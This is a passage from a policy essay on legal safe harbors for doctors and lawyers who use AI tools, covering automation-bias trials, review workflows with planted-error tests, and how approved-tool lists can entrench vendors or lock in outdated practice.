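Researchers have run randomized trials with doctors, who usually check AI advice using their own judgment. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied automation bias, which is the FDA's concern about software that gives doctors a single answer. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, they planted errors in the advice for three of the cases.

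In one trial, physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, even though all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead radiologists. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggested the right category, but only 46% when it suggested a wrong one.

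Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In a 2024 trial of 50 American physicians by Ethan Goh and colleagues, those using GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those using ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The same researchers found more benefit in a 2025 trial, in which 92 physicians decided on treatment and next steps. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone.

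Whether professionals see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own may matter less than one would expect. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a customized version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with ordinary resources averaged 75%, and the AI alone averaged 90%.

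Hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has entered a reading makes the first reading independent, which is useful for auditing, but this trial gives no sign that it makes the final diagnosis more accurate. All of these trials used written cases that someone had already summarized, which suit a language model better than a real clinic does. The models tested are also well behind those available in late 2026, so the scores for AI alone are out of date, though the doctors' habits have probably changed less.

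The strongest evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a workflow built around the AI software Transpara. The software scored each mammogram, and generally only the high-risk ones went to two radiologists. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Between screening rounds, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Radiologists had missed some of these cancers at screening.

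The trial was designed to show that the AI workflow was no worse, and it did. Using the software to direct the second reader to the riskiest scans reduced the number of human readings without increasing missed cancers. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial does not support removing people altogether.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

The trials involve two separate rates: how often a reviewer catches wrong output and how often the reviewer accepts correct output. Williams also identifies these as the rates to measure. A short calculation shows why a safe harbor needs both.

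Suppose AI makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 cases. Reviewers catch and fix 80% of them, leaving 10. They also wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct results, which adds 19 errors. Review leaves 29 errors instead of 50, so it is worthwhile.

If a better version of the AI makes only 5 errors in 1,000 results, the same reviewers would fail to correct 1 of them and would wrongly change about 20 of the 995 correct results. The reviewed work would then contain about 21 errors, roughly four times as many as without review.

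At these rates, review helps only if the AI makes more than about 24 errors in 1,000 cases. The general condition, where e is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct results that they wrongly change, is:

e > f ÷ (c + f)

Whether review helps depends mainly on how often reviewers wrongly change correct results. With the better AI, even reviewers who caught every AI error would leave about 20 errors, all of which they had introduced themselves. If reviewers wrongly changed only 0.2% of correct results, about 3 errors would remain and review would be worthwhile again.

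The example also assumes that reviewers perform equally well with both versions. They might catch a smaller share of the better AI's errors, because those are likely to be harder to see and people pay less attention when errors are rare. They might also overrule a tool less often once they trust it, and so make fewer wrong changes.

The most questionable assumption is that all errors are equally bad. Most chest scans are normal, so most wrong changes would send a healthy patient for another scan, while the AI's errors might be missed tumors. If a wrong change did a tenth as much harm as an AI error, reviewing the better AI's output would leave the equivalent of about 3 errors, down from the original 5.

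A workflow can reduce wrong changes directly. Suppose a second radiologist must agree before the first can overrule the AI, and backs 90% of the correct changes and 10% of the wrong ones:

| Errors left in 1,000 cases | No review | One reviewer | Changes need a second reviewer's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that makes 50 errors | 50 | 29 | About 16 |
| AI that makes 5 errors | 5 | About 21 | About 3 |

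The second reviewer blocks a few good corrections but far more bad ones, and has to look only at the cases in dispute.

Checking that citations exist is different because it should very rarely introduce errors. A lawyer who looks up a genuine case will nearly always find it, so the check is worth making even when fakes are rare, as long as it takes little time and money. The danger comes from shortcuts, such as deleting whatever an AI checker flags.

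### A model workflow for each example

The two running examples call for different workflows, but both workflows include a periodic test with planted errors. The tests are needed because records show only that someone performed a step, not that it worked. Airport security staff already face such tests, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

| | Lawyer writing a brief | Radiologist reading a chest scan |
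|---|---|---|
| **Permitted task** | Research and drafting with AI | Adult chest scans, using software authorized for them |
| **Check** | Open every authority in a database outside the AI tool. Confirm that it exists, is still good law, contains the quotation and supports the point. Then search separately for contrary precedent. | Read the scan and enter a result before seeing the AI's. Get a second radiologist's agreement before overruling the AI. |
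| **Record** | For each citation, the passage relied on, who read it and when. For the separate search, the terms and results. | Both radiologists' readings, the AI's result, the times, and any later diagnosis |
| **Planted-error test** | Practice briefs containing a fake case, an altered quotation, a misdescribed case and an overturned one, among genuine citations | Old scans with known outcomes, some shown with a false AI result |

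A lawyer could evade this workflow by opening the cases without reading them, or by asking the AI to pick the passages for the record. Requiring the lawyer to record a passage makes cheating slightly harder, and an auditor can compare a few passages with the claims in the brief. A lawyer who finds a problem might also fix only its appearance, as in *Leiske*, so the workflow should require the lawyer to check the legal point again after any correction. The search for contrary precedent is the easiest step to fake, because a careless search and a careful one that finds nothing leave similar records.

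Exceptions can also let firms skip verification. A model firm policy from the Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers, requires users to review all AI output "meticulously." It then lets the managing partner waive this for large datasets where full review would defeat the purpose of using AI. The exception is sensible for a million emails, which firms can check by sampling, as courts already expect in document review. But a busy firm could stretch it to cover a 40-page research memo. A safe harbor should limit the exception to tasks with a sampling method.

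Besides entering "normal" for every scan, radiologists could agree with the AI every time, since disagreeing requires a second opinion and takes longer. Radiologists who always agree will fail the planted false results. The second radiologist could also approve every request to overrule the AI without looking, so the test should include some mistaken requests.

The hospital could also cheat by planting only large, obvious tumors or warning staff on test days. An outside body should choose the scans and mix them into ordinary work, and a safeguard should keep the fake results out of patients' records.

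The tests must also be large enough to measure these rates reliably. A radiologist who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. It is even harder to measure how often radiologists wrongly change correct AI results, because at a rate of 2%, a test with 100 correct results would include only two such changes on average. A hospital would need to pool results across its radiologists to judge the workflow, and could use individual results only to find radiologists who are doing very badly.

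## Whether approved-tool lists entrench vendors

The model workflow for radiologists protects only readings made with authorized software, so radiologists would have little reason to buy from a vendor without authorization. A list of approved tools is easy for professionals to follow and for courts to apply, but it may also shield the vendors on it from competition.

The argument that approved-tool lists entrench vendors has three premises. Approval costs a vendor about the same whether its product has many users or few. Legal protection makes approved products worth more to professionals. Already approved vendors help write the criteria for everyone else. If all three are true, new vendors stay out, and the established ones can charge more and improve their products less.

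### What approval costs per user

Suppose approval costs $500,000. A vendor with 50,000 users spends $10 per user on it, while a vendor with 500 users spends $1,000. If each quarterly update needs its own approval, those costs rise to $40 and $4,000 per user each year, which is another reason to approve a plan for updates in advance.

For a startup that expects to grow, the obstacle is smaller than these figures suggest, because investors may pay the $500,000 in the hope of reaching 50,000 users. The cost is a bigger obstacle for a tool that will never have many users, such as software for reading the scans of premature babies. A list is therefore more likely to eliminate niche products than ambitious rivals.

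The earlier worked example gives a rough estimate for the second premise. A user facing strict courts spent $3,500 per use on checks without a safe harbor and $1,000 with one. If only approved tools qualified, that user would pay up to $2,500 more per use for an approved tool than for an identical unapproved one. At the same price, the user would still choose the approved tool even if an unapproved one saved an extra $1,000 per use. Under lenient courts, the approved tool's advantage would be only $200 because users had little liability to avoid. Lists therefore distort competition most in professions where users face the most liability.

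Approval can also help a newcomer. Without a list, a cautious hospital may buy from a company it has heard of, and an unknown vendor has no easy way to prove that its software is as good. Two American histories show these effects in practice.

### Credit rating agencies after 1975

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In June 1975 the SEC began letting securities brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. To prevent bogus agencies from selling top grades, it accepted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" and immediately gave that status to three established agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

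Other agencies found it hard to join them. According to Lawrence White's *A New Law for the Bond Rating Industry* (2007), the SEC published no criteria, and applicants could wait years for a letter from its staff. The SEC recognized only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three again by 2000.

Recognition was valuable to the agencies that received it. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) cites a study of DBRS, a Canadian agency that the SEC recognized in 2003. DBRS's ratings had significantly more influence on borrowers' interest rates after recognition. This supports the second premise, but it also shows that a smaller competitor benefited from approval.

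Behr and colleagues then tested whether the 1975 rule made the incumbents careless. They compared companies that Moody's rated before the rule with companies it rated between July 1975 and December 1978, and followed both groups to the end of 1987. Companies with the same rating were more likely to default if Moody's had rated them after the rule. In the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, companies that started at Baa, the lowest investment grade, were 19% more likely to fall below that grade if rated after the rule.

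The researchers found no similar effect when they tested other years as the rule's start date, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation. The evidence still comes from one agency and one rule change, in a decade when much else about the bond market changed. But it fits the entrenchment argument well, because after the rule change borrowers needed a recognized rating whether or not investors trusted it.

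The third premise also has some support. In 2005 the SEC proposed, but never adopted, criteria requiring an agency's ratings to be free to the public and generally accepted by the main users of ratings. The first condition suited the incumbents, which charged the companies they rated, and excluded agencies that charged subscribers. The second was hard to meet without recognition. White shows that the criteria matched the incumbents' business, though not that the incumbents wrote them.

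### Open registration and the attempt to remove ratings from the rules

In 2006 Congress replaced the staff letters with open registration. An agency with three years of experience could apply, and the SEC had 90 days to register it or begin proceedings on whether to refuse. By June 2026, 11 agencies were registered, according to an SEC notice on the registration form.

The three largest agencies lost little market share. Their share of all outstanding ratings was 98.8% in 2007. It was 96% in the SEC's 2012 report, according to Inside Mortgage Finance (2012), and 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to the SEC's 2025 staff report.

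Those totals understate competition, because 77% of all ratings are for government bonds, where the big three have nearly the whole market. Without government bonds, their share falls to about 79%. A.M. Best has more ratings of insurance companies than any other agency. KBRA, another smaller agency, rated 63% by value of the private commercial mortgage-backed securities issued in 2023, more than Moody's or S&P. (Several agencies often rate the same security.) Open registration seems to have helped specialists most, although KBRA and others might have done well in these markets without it.

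The law still favors credit rating agencies that already have customers. An applicant for SEC registration normally needs statements from ten institutional investors that they have used its ratings for at least three years. Pacific Credit Rating had been issuing ratings since 1995 when the SEC registered it in January 2026, according to the registration order. A similar rule for AI would keep out any new tool that professionals were unwilling to use without legal protection.

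After top-rated mortgage securities collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to end official reliance on credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace requirements to rely on ratings in their regulations with other standards. In *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*, Soroushian (2016) reports that the agencies wrote their own definitions of creditworthiness, required particular models or hired other outside firms to set credit standards, and that each approach had problems. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) argues that the reform failed and that regulators' reliance on ratings was still pervasive.

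Private investors also kept using ratings. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2021), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in Financial Markets*, found that the share of American bond funds using ratings in their published investment rules rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020. The old regulations are probably not the only reason, since ratings are familiar and free for investors to use, and the researchers think there may be no practical alternative. But many funds' guidelines name the big three agencies, as the SEC staff report notes, and some bond indexes accept only certain agencies' ratings.

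A list of approved AI tools could spread the same way. Malpractice insurers might copy it into their policies, and hospitals into their purchasing rules. If a legislature later repealed the list, those private rules would remain. A vendor that had never been on the list would then have to persuade each insurer and hospital separately.

### Certified health records

In 2009 Congress offered hospitals and doctors subsidies to replace paper files with electronic health records, but only if they used certified products. The subsidies helped spread the technology. Bobek (2026) reports in *Most common hospital EHR systems by market share* that 96% of hospitals now have it.

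The market also became much more concentrated. Altera Digital Health's *Who actually comes last in an anticompetitive EHR Market?* (2026) states that it went from "competitive" in 2012 to "highly concentrated" by 2021 under the standards of the federal antitrust agencies. Altera sells a competing product, so it has a reason to complain, but other figures point the same way. Definitive Healthcare gives these shares of American hospitals:

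| Supplier | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Epic | 37.7% |
| Oracle Cerner | 21.7% |
| Meditech | 13.2% |
| Altera | 3.4% |
| Hospitals' own software | 1.3% |

Antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Definitive Healthcare's full list of ten suppliers gives a score of about 2,150. That is highly concentrated under the agencies' 2023 guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800, but not under the previous version, which set it at 2,500.

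Certification is probably not to blame for most of this. The leading vendors all had certified products, so certification cannot explain why Epic pulled ahead of Oracle Cerner. Health Data Management's *Unpacking the dynamics of the hospital EMR market* attributes Epic's lead to satisfied customers and products that work together.

Hospital mergers explain another part. When a hospital system buys a smaller hospital, it usually wants both to use the same records software. The American Medical Association found that 78% of hospitals belong to systems and that concentration in hospital markets rose between 2013 and 2021. HIT Consultant (2023) attributes 13 of Meditech's hospital losses in 2022 to mergers and to large customers standardizing their software. Health systems drove most purchasing decisions in 2024, according to KLAS Research's *Partnership Vital in EHR Decisions*.

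Network effects also favor established vendors, because a records system is more useful when neighboring hospitals have it too. In 2022, nine Meditech customers on older software left for other vendors, and many of them preferred arrangements that let a small hospital share a larger one's Epic system.

Certification could still have driven out small vendors, or led hospitals that wrote their own software to give it up because they had nobody to share the cost with. But mergers and the expense of maintaining software could have had the same effects, and the subsidies covered so much of the hospital market that there is no obvious comparison group. Researchers could learn more from nursing homes, most of which were not eligible for the subsidies. If the market for nursing home records software became just as concentrated, certification was probably not the main cause of concentration in the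 hospital market.

Certification can also make competition easier. In 2020 ONC, the federal office for health information technology, added a certification condition requiring standard interfaces that let other companies' software access the data in a certified product. A list of approved AI tools could similarly require vendors to let hospitals export their past readings and test results in a standard format, so that a hospital could change vendors without losing its records.

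### Certifiers that compete by being lenient

A certifier that fails too many products may lose customers. California's legislative staff raised this risk about SB 813, whose sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Credit ratings show what can happen when certifiers compete for the companies they judge. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch, long a distant third to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch expanded, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Economists have argued over whether Fitch's growth was the cause, since Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings were rising anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reexamined the data with this kind of problem in mind.

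The evidence on government credit ratings is more mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Leniency is harder to detect when certificates are secret. The association of state insurance regulators studied private ratings, which agencies give only to selected investors, and found that smaller agencies gave notably higher ratings on average. Financial Times coverage collected by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reports that the rating agency KBRA called the research "statistically unsound," and the association later withdrew the research. The dispute would be easier to settle if outsiders could compare the ratings with later defaults.

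Rules that keep certifiers independent can also shut out new ones. The SEC forbids a credit rating agency to rate a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue, because the agency would be reluctant to offend that client. A small agency reaches 10% quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that the SEC once gave KBRA a temporary exemption but in March 2026 refused one to Egan-Jones, which had received an unusually large order.

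California's ban on auditors' fees that depend on the result helps, but a vendor can still choose a more lenient auditor next time. It would be better for a regulator to assign the certifier and pay it from a common fund. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, economists did this with the auditors who measure factories' pollution, and also had some of the measurements repeated. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment tested these changes together, an AI regulator should probably copy the repeat checks as well.

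Regulators should also name certifiers that do bad work. SEC examiners criticized one small credit rating agency for targets that rewarded analysts for speed without regard to quality, but the staff report does not name the agency. Partnoy argues that withholding names spares agencies the loss of reputation that might improve their behavior.

### Ways to keep the list open

Lawmakers can avoid naming products by setting a performance standard. A safe harbor might cover any chest-scan software that finds at least 92% of tumors in an independent test without too many false alarms. White recommended judging rating agencies this way, by how well they predict defaults rather than how they train their analysts. The best evidence that the approach is practical comes from document review, where courts already accept measured results from any product.

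Requiring vendors to publish performance figures seems to do less to prevent entrenchment than setting a standard they must meet. Credit rating agencies have had to disclose their performance figures since the 2006 reform, and the three largest have still kept most of the market.

A performance standard does not remove the fixed cost, because somebody has to collect the scans and establish the right answers. If every vendor does this separately, small ones suffer most. A public body could build one test for everybody. It would publish some examples and keep the scored ones secret, so that vendors could not train their software on the answers. NIST already tests face recognition software free of charge, on photographs the developers have not seen. If a public test for chest-scan software cut a vendor's cost from $500,000 to $20,000, the vendor with 500 users would pay $40 per user instead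 of $1,000.

Mutual recognition, under which one state accepts another's approval, matters most if many states create lists. Fifty separate approvals at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, or $500 per user even for the vendor with 50,000 users. Finance has some experience with approval across borders, as Egan-Jones is registered in the United States, certified by ESMA and recognized by the British regulator. This shows that such arrangements can work, but not that they increase competition. Under mutual recognition, vendors might all apply to the most lenient state, so states would need a common minimum test.

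Fee discounts for small vendors are easy to create, and the FDA already charges small companies a quarter of the standard fee for 510(k) clearance. But producing the evidence for an application can cost far more than the fee, so a fee discount alone does little to help them.

If one law firm pays to have an open-weight model approved, its competitors can use the same model without paying for approval, because anyone can download and run it. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first. A public test could solve this if any user could nominate a model and the results were published. The approval would have to specify the exact files and settings, and a firm that retrained the model would need to test it again.

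Hospitals and firms that build their own tools should get the same protection if the tools pass the same test. Otherwise a hospital might replace its own excellent software with a weaker commercial product just to protect its radiologists from lawsuits. Someone outside the hospital should grade the test. The test should include scans from the hospital's own patients and machines, because a tool built for one hospital needs to work only there.

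## Whether safe harbors lock in obsolete practice

A fair test can keep a list of tools open to new vendors, but the workflow around those tools can still go out of date. Courts dealt with outdated practice long before AI. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but the crews missed them because their personal radios did not work. Only one tug company regularly supplied radios, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had followed the custom of the trade.

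A federal appeals court in New York rejected that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). An adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

A safe harbor can prevent a court from reaching that conclusion. Suppose that in 1920 Congress had given tug owners an affirmative defense if the captain checked the barometer before leaving port. An owner who proved that the captain had checked it would have won in 1932 despite the missing radios.

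A safe harbor would remove less of this scrutiny for doctors, because courts long let the profession set its own standard. But medical custom changes as doctors change their habits, whereas the text of a safe harbor stays the same until someone rewrites it.

### Why a better method can cost its user more

*Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein 2008) argues that relying on custom "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators." A doctor who harms a patient with the customary method can point to colleagues who do the same, but a doctor who harms a patient with a new method has no such defense, even if the new method harms fewer patients overall.

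A safe harbor for the old method makes the difference larger. In the earlier example, the approved check cost $1,000 and left a 0.3% risk of a $1,000,000 error. Suppose someone invents a check that also costs $1,000 but leaves a 0.1% risk. After an error, strict courts find users of either check negligent 90% of the time and lenient courts do so 10% of the time, unless the safe harbor protects the user.

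| | Old check, no safe harbor | Old check, protected | New check, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost to society | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| User's cost, strict courts | $3,700 | $1,000 | $1,900 |
| User's cost, lenient courts | $1,300 | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Without a safe harbor, the new check would be the user's cheapest option under either kind of court. Once the law protects the old check, the user keeps it, which costs society an extra $2,000 per use.

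Parchomovsky and Stein's argument only partly describes current law. Outside medicine, following custom is not a complete defense under *The T.J. Hooper*. Within medicine, a doctor may rely on a method that only a respectable minority accepts. Mock jurors also rated doctors who followed an AI system's nonstandard advice almost as highly as those who followed its standard advice. Liability is also only one influence on innovation. Henderson (2016), in *Torts v. Technology*, points out that limited shareholder liability and intellectual property law encourage it. But these mostly benefit vendors. A radiologist who finds a better way to check scans is unlikely to make money from it, so the risk of a lawsuit may matter more to them.

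### New devices compared with old ones

The FDA's 510(k) route is a large-scale test of what happens when the law judges new medical devices by comparing them with older ones. The older device, called the predicate, can even have had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious type.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. In the next generation, devices that relied on a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

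The 44.1% figure covers only recalled devices, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is overall. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 94% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. Only 0.8% cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, but their chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher. The average for all devices was 11.4%.

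Everhart and colleagues also found that devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. One explanation is that people have had more time to find the defects in an older design. The main danger shown in the 510(k) data is therefore copying a product with known faults. A safe harbor could avoid much of this danger by excluding any tool or workflow with an unresolved safety problem.

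But recalls are a poor measure of obsolescence. If chest-scan software still finds 85% of tumors, as it did when the FDA cleared it, nobody will recall it just because newer products find 95%. A new product can also get clearance by matching the older one. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 back to products sold before 1976. One of those early meshes had 183 descendants. For the 11 meshes with the most descendants, the FDA's public summaries contained no clinical data.

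The 510(k) route still allows technology to change. Lefkovich, Rothenberg and Wang (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how a series of clearances, each for a slightly different device, can add up to a large change. Fuller review also doesn't guarantee fewer recalls. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices, probably because premarket approval is for the riskiest products.

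Yale researcher Joseph Ross, quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), says that fixing the rule on recalled predicates would take an act of Congress. Problems with AI devices appear much faster than Congress usually acts. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, half of them within 1.2 years of authorization and about three-quarters within 2.9 years. Many of the devices were new, so later recalls will raise those times, but a board that reviewed a workflow every three years would have missed most of these recalls until its next review.

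### Antitrust safety zones that lasted three decades

Regulators can usually change their own guidance faster than Congress can change a statute, but they might not do so. In September 1993, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued antitrust policy statements for health care. The agencies expanded these in 1996 and added another statement in 2011 for groups of providers in a Medicare program. Some created "safety zones," which Bradley's *DOJ's Antitrust Division Withdraws Healthcare Antitrust Policy Statements* (2023) says gave hospitals and doctors "a modicum of certainty" about how the agencies would respond.

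One safety zone covered surveys of prices and wages. Competing hospitals could take part if an outside party ran the survey, the data was more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. These conditions were meant to stop anyone from working out a competitor's current prices from old averages.

The Justice Department withdrew all three sets of statements on February 3, 2023, when they were 29, 26 and 11 years old. It said that health care had changed significantly since 1993 and that the statements had become "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. Doha Mekki, a senior antitrust official, had given a more specific reason in a speech the day before, saying that companies could now use software to learn about a competitor's strategy from huge amounts of old, aggregated data. The three-month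 rule had been a sensible way to identify harmless data until better software made that data useful.

The department offered no replacement and said it would judge cases individually. Steptoe's *The DOJ Withdraws Three Outdated Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* warned that the change could affect information sharing in every industry, since companies outside health care had used the same conditions. American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* objected that hospitals no longer had clear guidance. The Federal Trade Commission added to the confusion by not withdrawing its support until that July. The agencies kept the safety zones too long and then removed them too abruptly. A medical board could easily make both mistakes with an AI workflow.

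### Encrypted data and the December 2026 disclosures

Laws that excuse companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data must define encryption. Most states define it in general terms, for example as a process that makes data unreadable without a key. Federal health privacy law instead uses a list of approved methods. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a hospital must notify patients only if the stolen data was "unsecured," and the health department must specify which methods make data secure and update its guidance every year.

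HHS issued the first version of the list in April 2009. The law requires annual updates, but the HHS page with the list gives July 26, 2013 as its last review date. The list refers to several NIST publications and, for data in transit, also allows other methods validated under FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for the hardware and software that perform encryption. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, a new standard superseded FIPS 140-2 in 2019, and the last of the old certificates were due to move to a historical list in September 2026.

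Tennessee tried to make its definition update automatically. The text on FindLaw requires encryption to follow "the current version" of FIPS 140-2. *Tennessee (Re)Amends its Data Breach Notification Law* (Shinabarger, 2017) noted that no other state's breach law cited the FIPS standard. Because the legislature specified 140-2, a company that has moved to FIPS 140-3 must argue that 140-3 is the current version of 140-2. A court would probably agree, but adding "or its successor" would have avoided the question.

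Encryption can also fail suddenly. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

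Suppose thieves intercept a hospital's encrypted patient records in January 2027. If the hospital used a method on the HHS list, it can argue that the data was secure and that it need not tell patients. If the method has one of the undisclosed weaknesses, the thieves may be able to read the records later. Changing the list afterwards would not help those patients, because the thieves would already have a copy. This concern is realistic. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

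The announcement does not show that any hospital's encryption has failed. Post-quantum standards mainly replace the methods computers use to exchange keys and sign messages, so the weaknesses may have little effect on the files on a stolen laptop. Hospitals and courts cannot tell whether those files are at risk until someone names the algorithms. Legislators could still prepare by requiring companies to notify people if a regulator later declares that the encryption on their stolen data no longer works.

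Replacing the old methods with the post-quantum ones in every statute would risk repeating the problem. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic had separately published research that left it "somewhat less confident" in the long-term mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, although it had found no practical way to break them. Otto adds that the NSA's advice treats the ability to replace encryption, which NIST calls crypto agility, as equal in importance to the encryption's strength. A law has similar agility if an official can remove a failed method without waiting for the legislature.

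### What slow revision costs

The cost of an outdated workflow depends on how fast better methods appear. Suppose a board approves the best available method, which makes errors in 2% of cases, and the best method's error rate then halves each year. If the board does nothing for *T* years, the approved method's average excess error rate, in percentage points, is:

2 × [1 − (1 − 2^(−T)) ÷ (T × ln 2)]

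Over three years this comes to about 1.16 points. If the board instead switches to the best method at the start of each year, the average over the same three years is about 0.33 points.

| | Excess with revision every three years | Excess with yearly revision |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.56 points | 0.56 points |
| Year 2 | 1.28 points | 0.28 points |
| Year 3 | 1.64 points | 0.14 points |
| Average | 1.16 points | 0.33 points |

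For a hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year, yearly revision would prevent about 250 errors over the three years.

The benefit is much smaller when progress is slow. If the best method's error rate fell by only 10% a year, the two averages would be about 0.29 and 0.09 points, and yearly revision would prevent about 58 errors. The example also assumes that the board can recognize the best method immediately. If testing takes a year, the approved method makes twice as many errors as the best one on the day the board approves it.

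The newest method is not always the best. Fabricated citations rose after GPT-4o, for example, so a board should not approve new models automatically.

### Ways to keep protection current

An expiry date forces somebody to reconsider the workflow, but it works best if the replacement is ready first. The US Secretary of Commerce approved the successor to FIPS 140-2 in 2019, so vendors had years of notice before the old certificates moved to the historical list, and existing systems can still use the older products. That seven-year transition would be far too long for AI, but it let companies plan for the change, unlike the hospitals that lost their antitrust safety zones. If a committee misses its deadline for a replacement, an expiry date can leave careful professionals with no protection.

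A safe harbor can keep up with a standard without waiting for the legislature if it automatically adopts each revision. Ohio's data security law does this and gives organizations a year to comply with each new version. The protection then stays current only if the standards body updates its standard, and some state courts object when legislators adopt a private body's future rules in advance. For software, a safe harbor can similarly refer to a device "as updated under its authorized plan."

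If the rules also accept an expert's judgment, as HIPAA does, a professional can use a better method before the board approves it. But it is hard to prove that the method is better. With separate cases for each method and the usual statistical thresholds, an expert would need about 2,300 cases per method to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% rate, and about 9,400 to distinguish 0.25% from 0.5%. A large hospital could test that many cases, but a two-lawyer firm could not, so small firms would need to rely on published tests.

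Removing protection from anyone who knows of a defect deals with dangerous tools faster than any scheduled revision, but it does nothing about a method that works as well as ever but is now worse than newer ones. It also gives professionals a reason to avoid learning about problems, unless the law treats them as knowing about any defect that the vendor or regulator has reported to them. Prompt reporting would then be essential, and even the RISE Act's 30-day limit for updating documents could leave users unaware of a defect for a month. The December encryption weaknesses are a harder case, because users cannot know which methods to stop using while the details are secret.

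The most direct answer to Parchomovsky and Stein's concern is to protect any method that someone has shown to be at least as safe as the approved one. In the table of old and new checks, this would cut the cost of the new check to $1,000, the same as the old one, so the user would no longer pay more for the better method but would save nothing by switching to it. A board would therefore need to protect the new method soon after testing it and set a date to end protection of the old one.

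### The price of frequent revision

Each revision reduces some of the certainty that the rule was meant to provide. Staff have to learn new steps, insurers have to decide whether to accept them, and lawyers have to work out what changed. Suppose each revision costs the hospital $100,000 in training and new software. Revising yearly instead of every three years then adds two revisions, or $200,000, over three years. If the best method's error rate halves each year, yearly revision is worthwhile when an average error does more than $800 of harm. If progress is slow, the threshold is about $3,400. Yearly revision would be easy to justify for missed tumors but harder for minor mistakes in routine letters.

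Giving professionals time to adapt restores some certainty but delays the benefits of each revision. If everyone kept using the old method for a full year after each revision, the average excess under yearly revision would rise from 0.33 to about 0.83 points, which would erase three-fifths of the gain from revising every year instead of every three. With a three-month transition, it would be about 0.45 points. A year seems reasonable for rebuilding a company's security program, as in Ohio, but too long for adding one step to how a radiologist reads scans.

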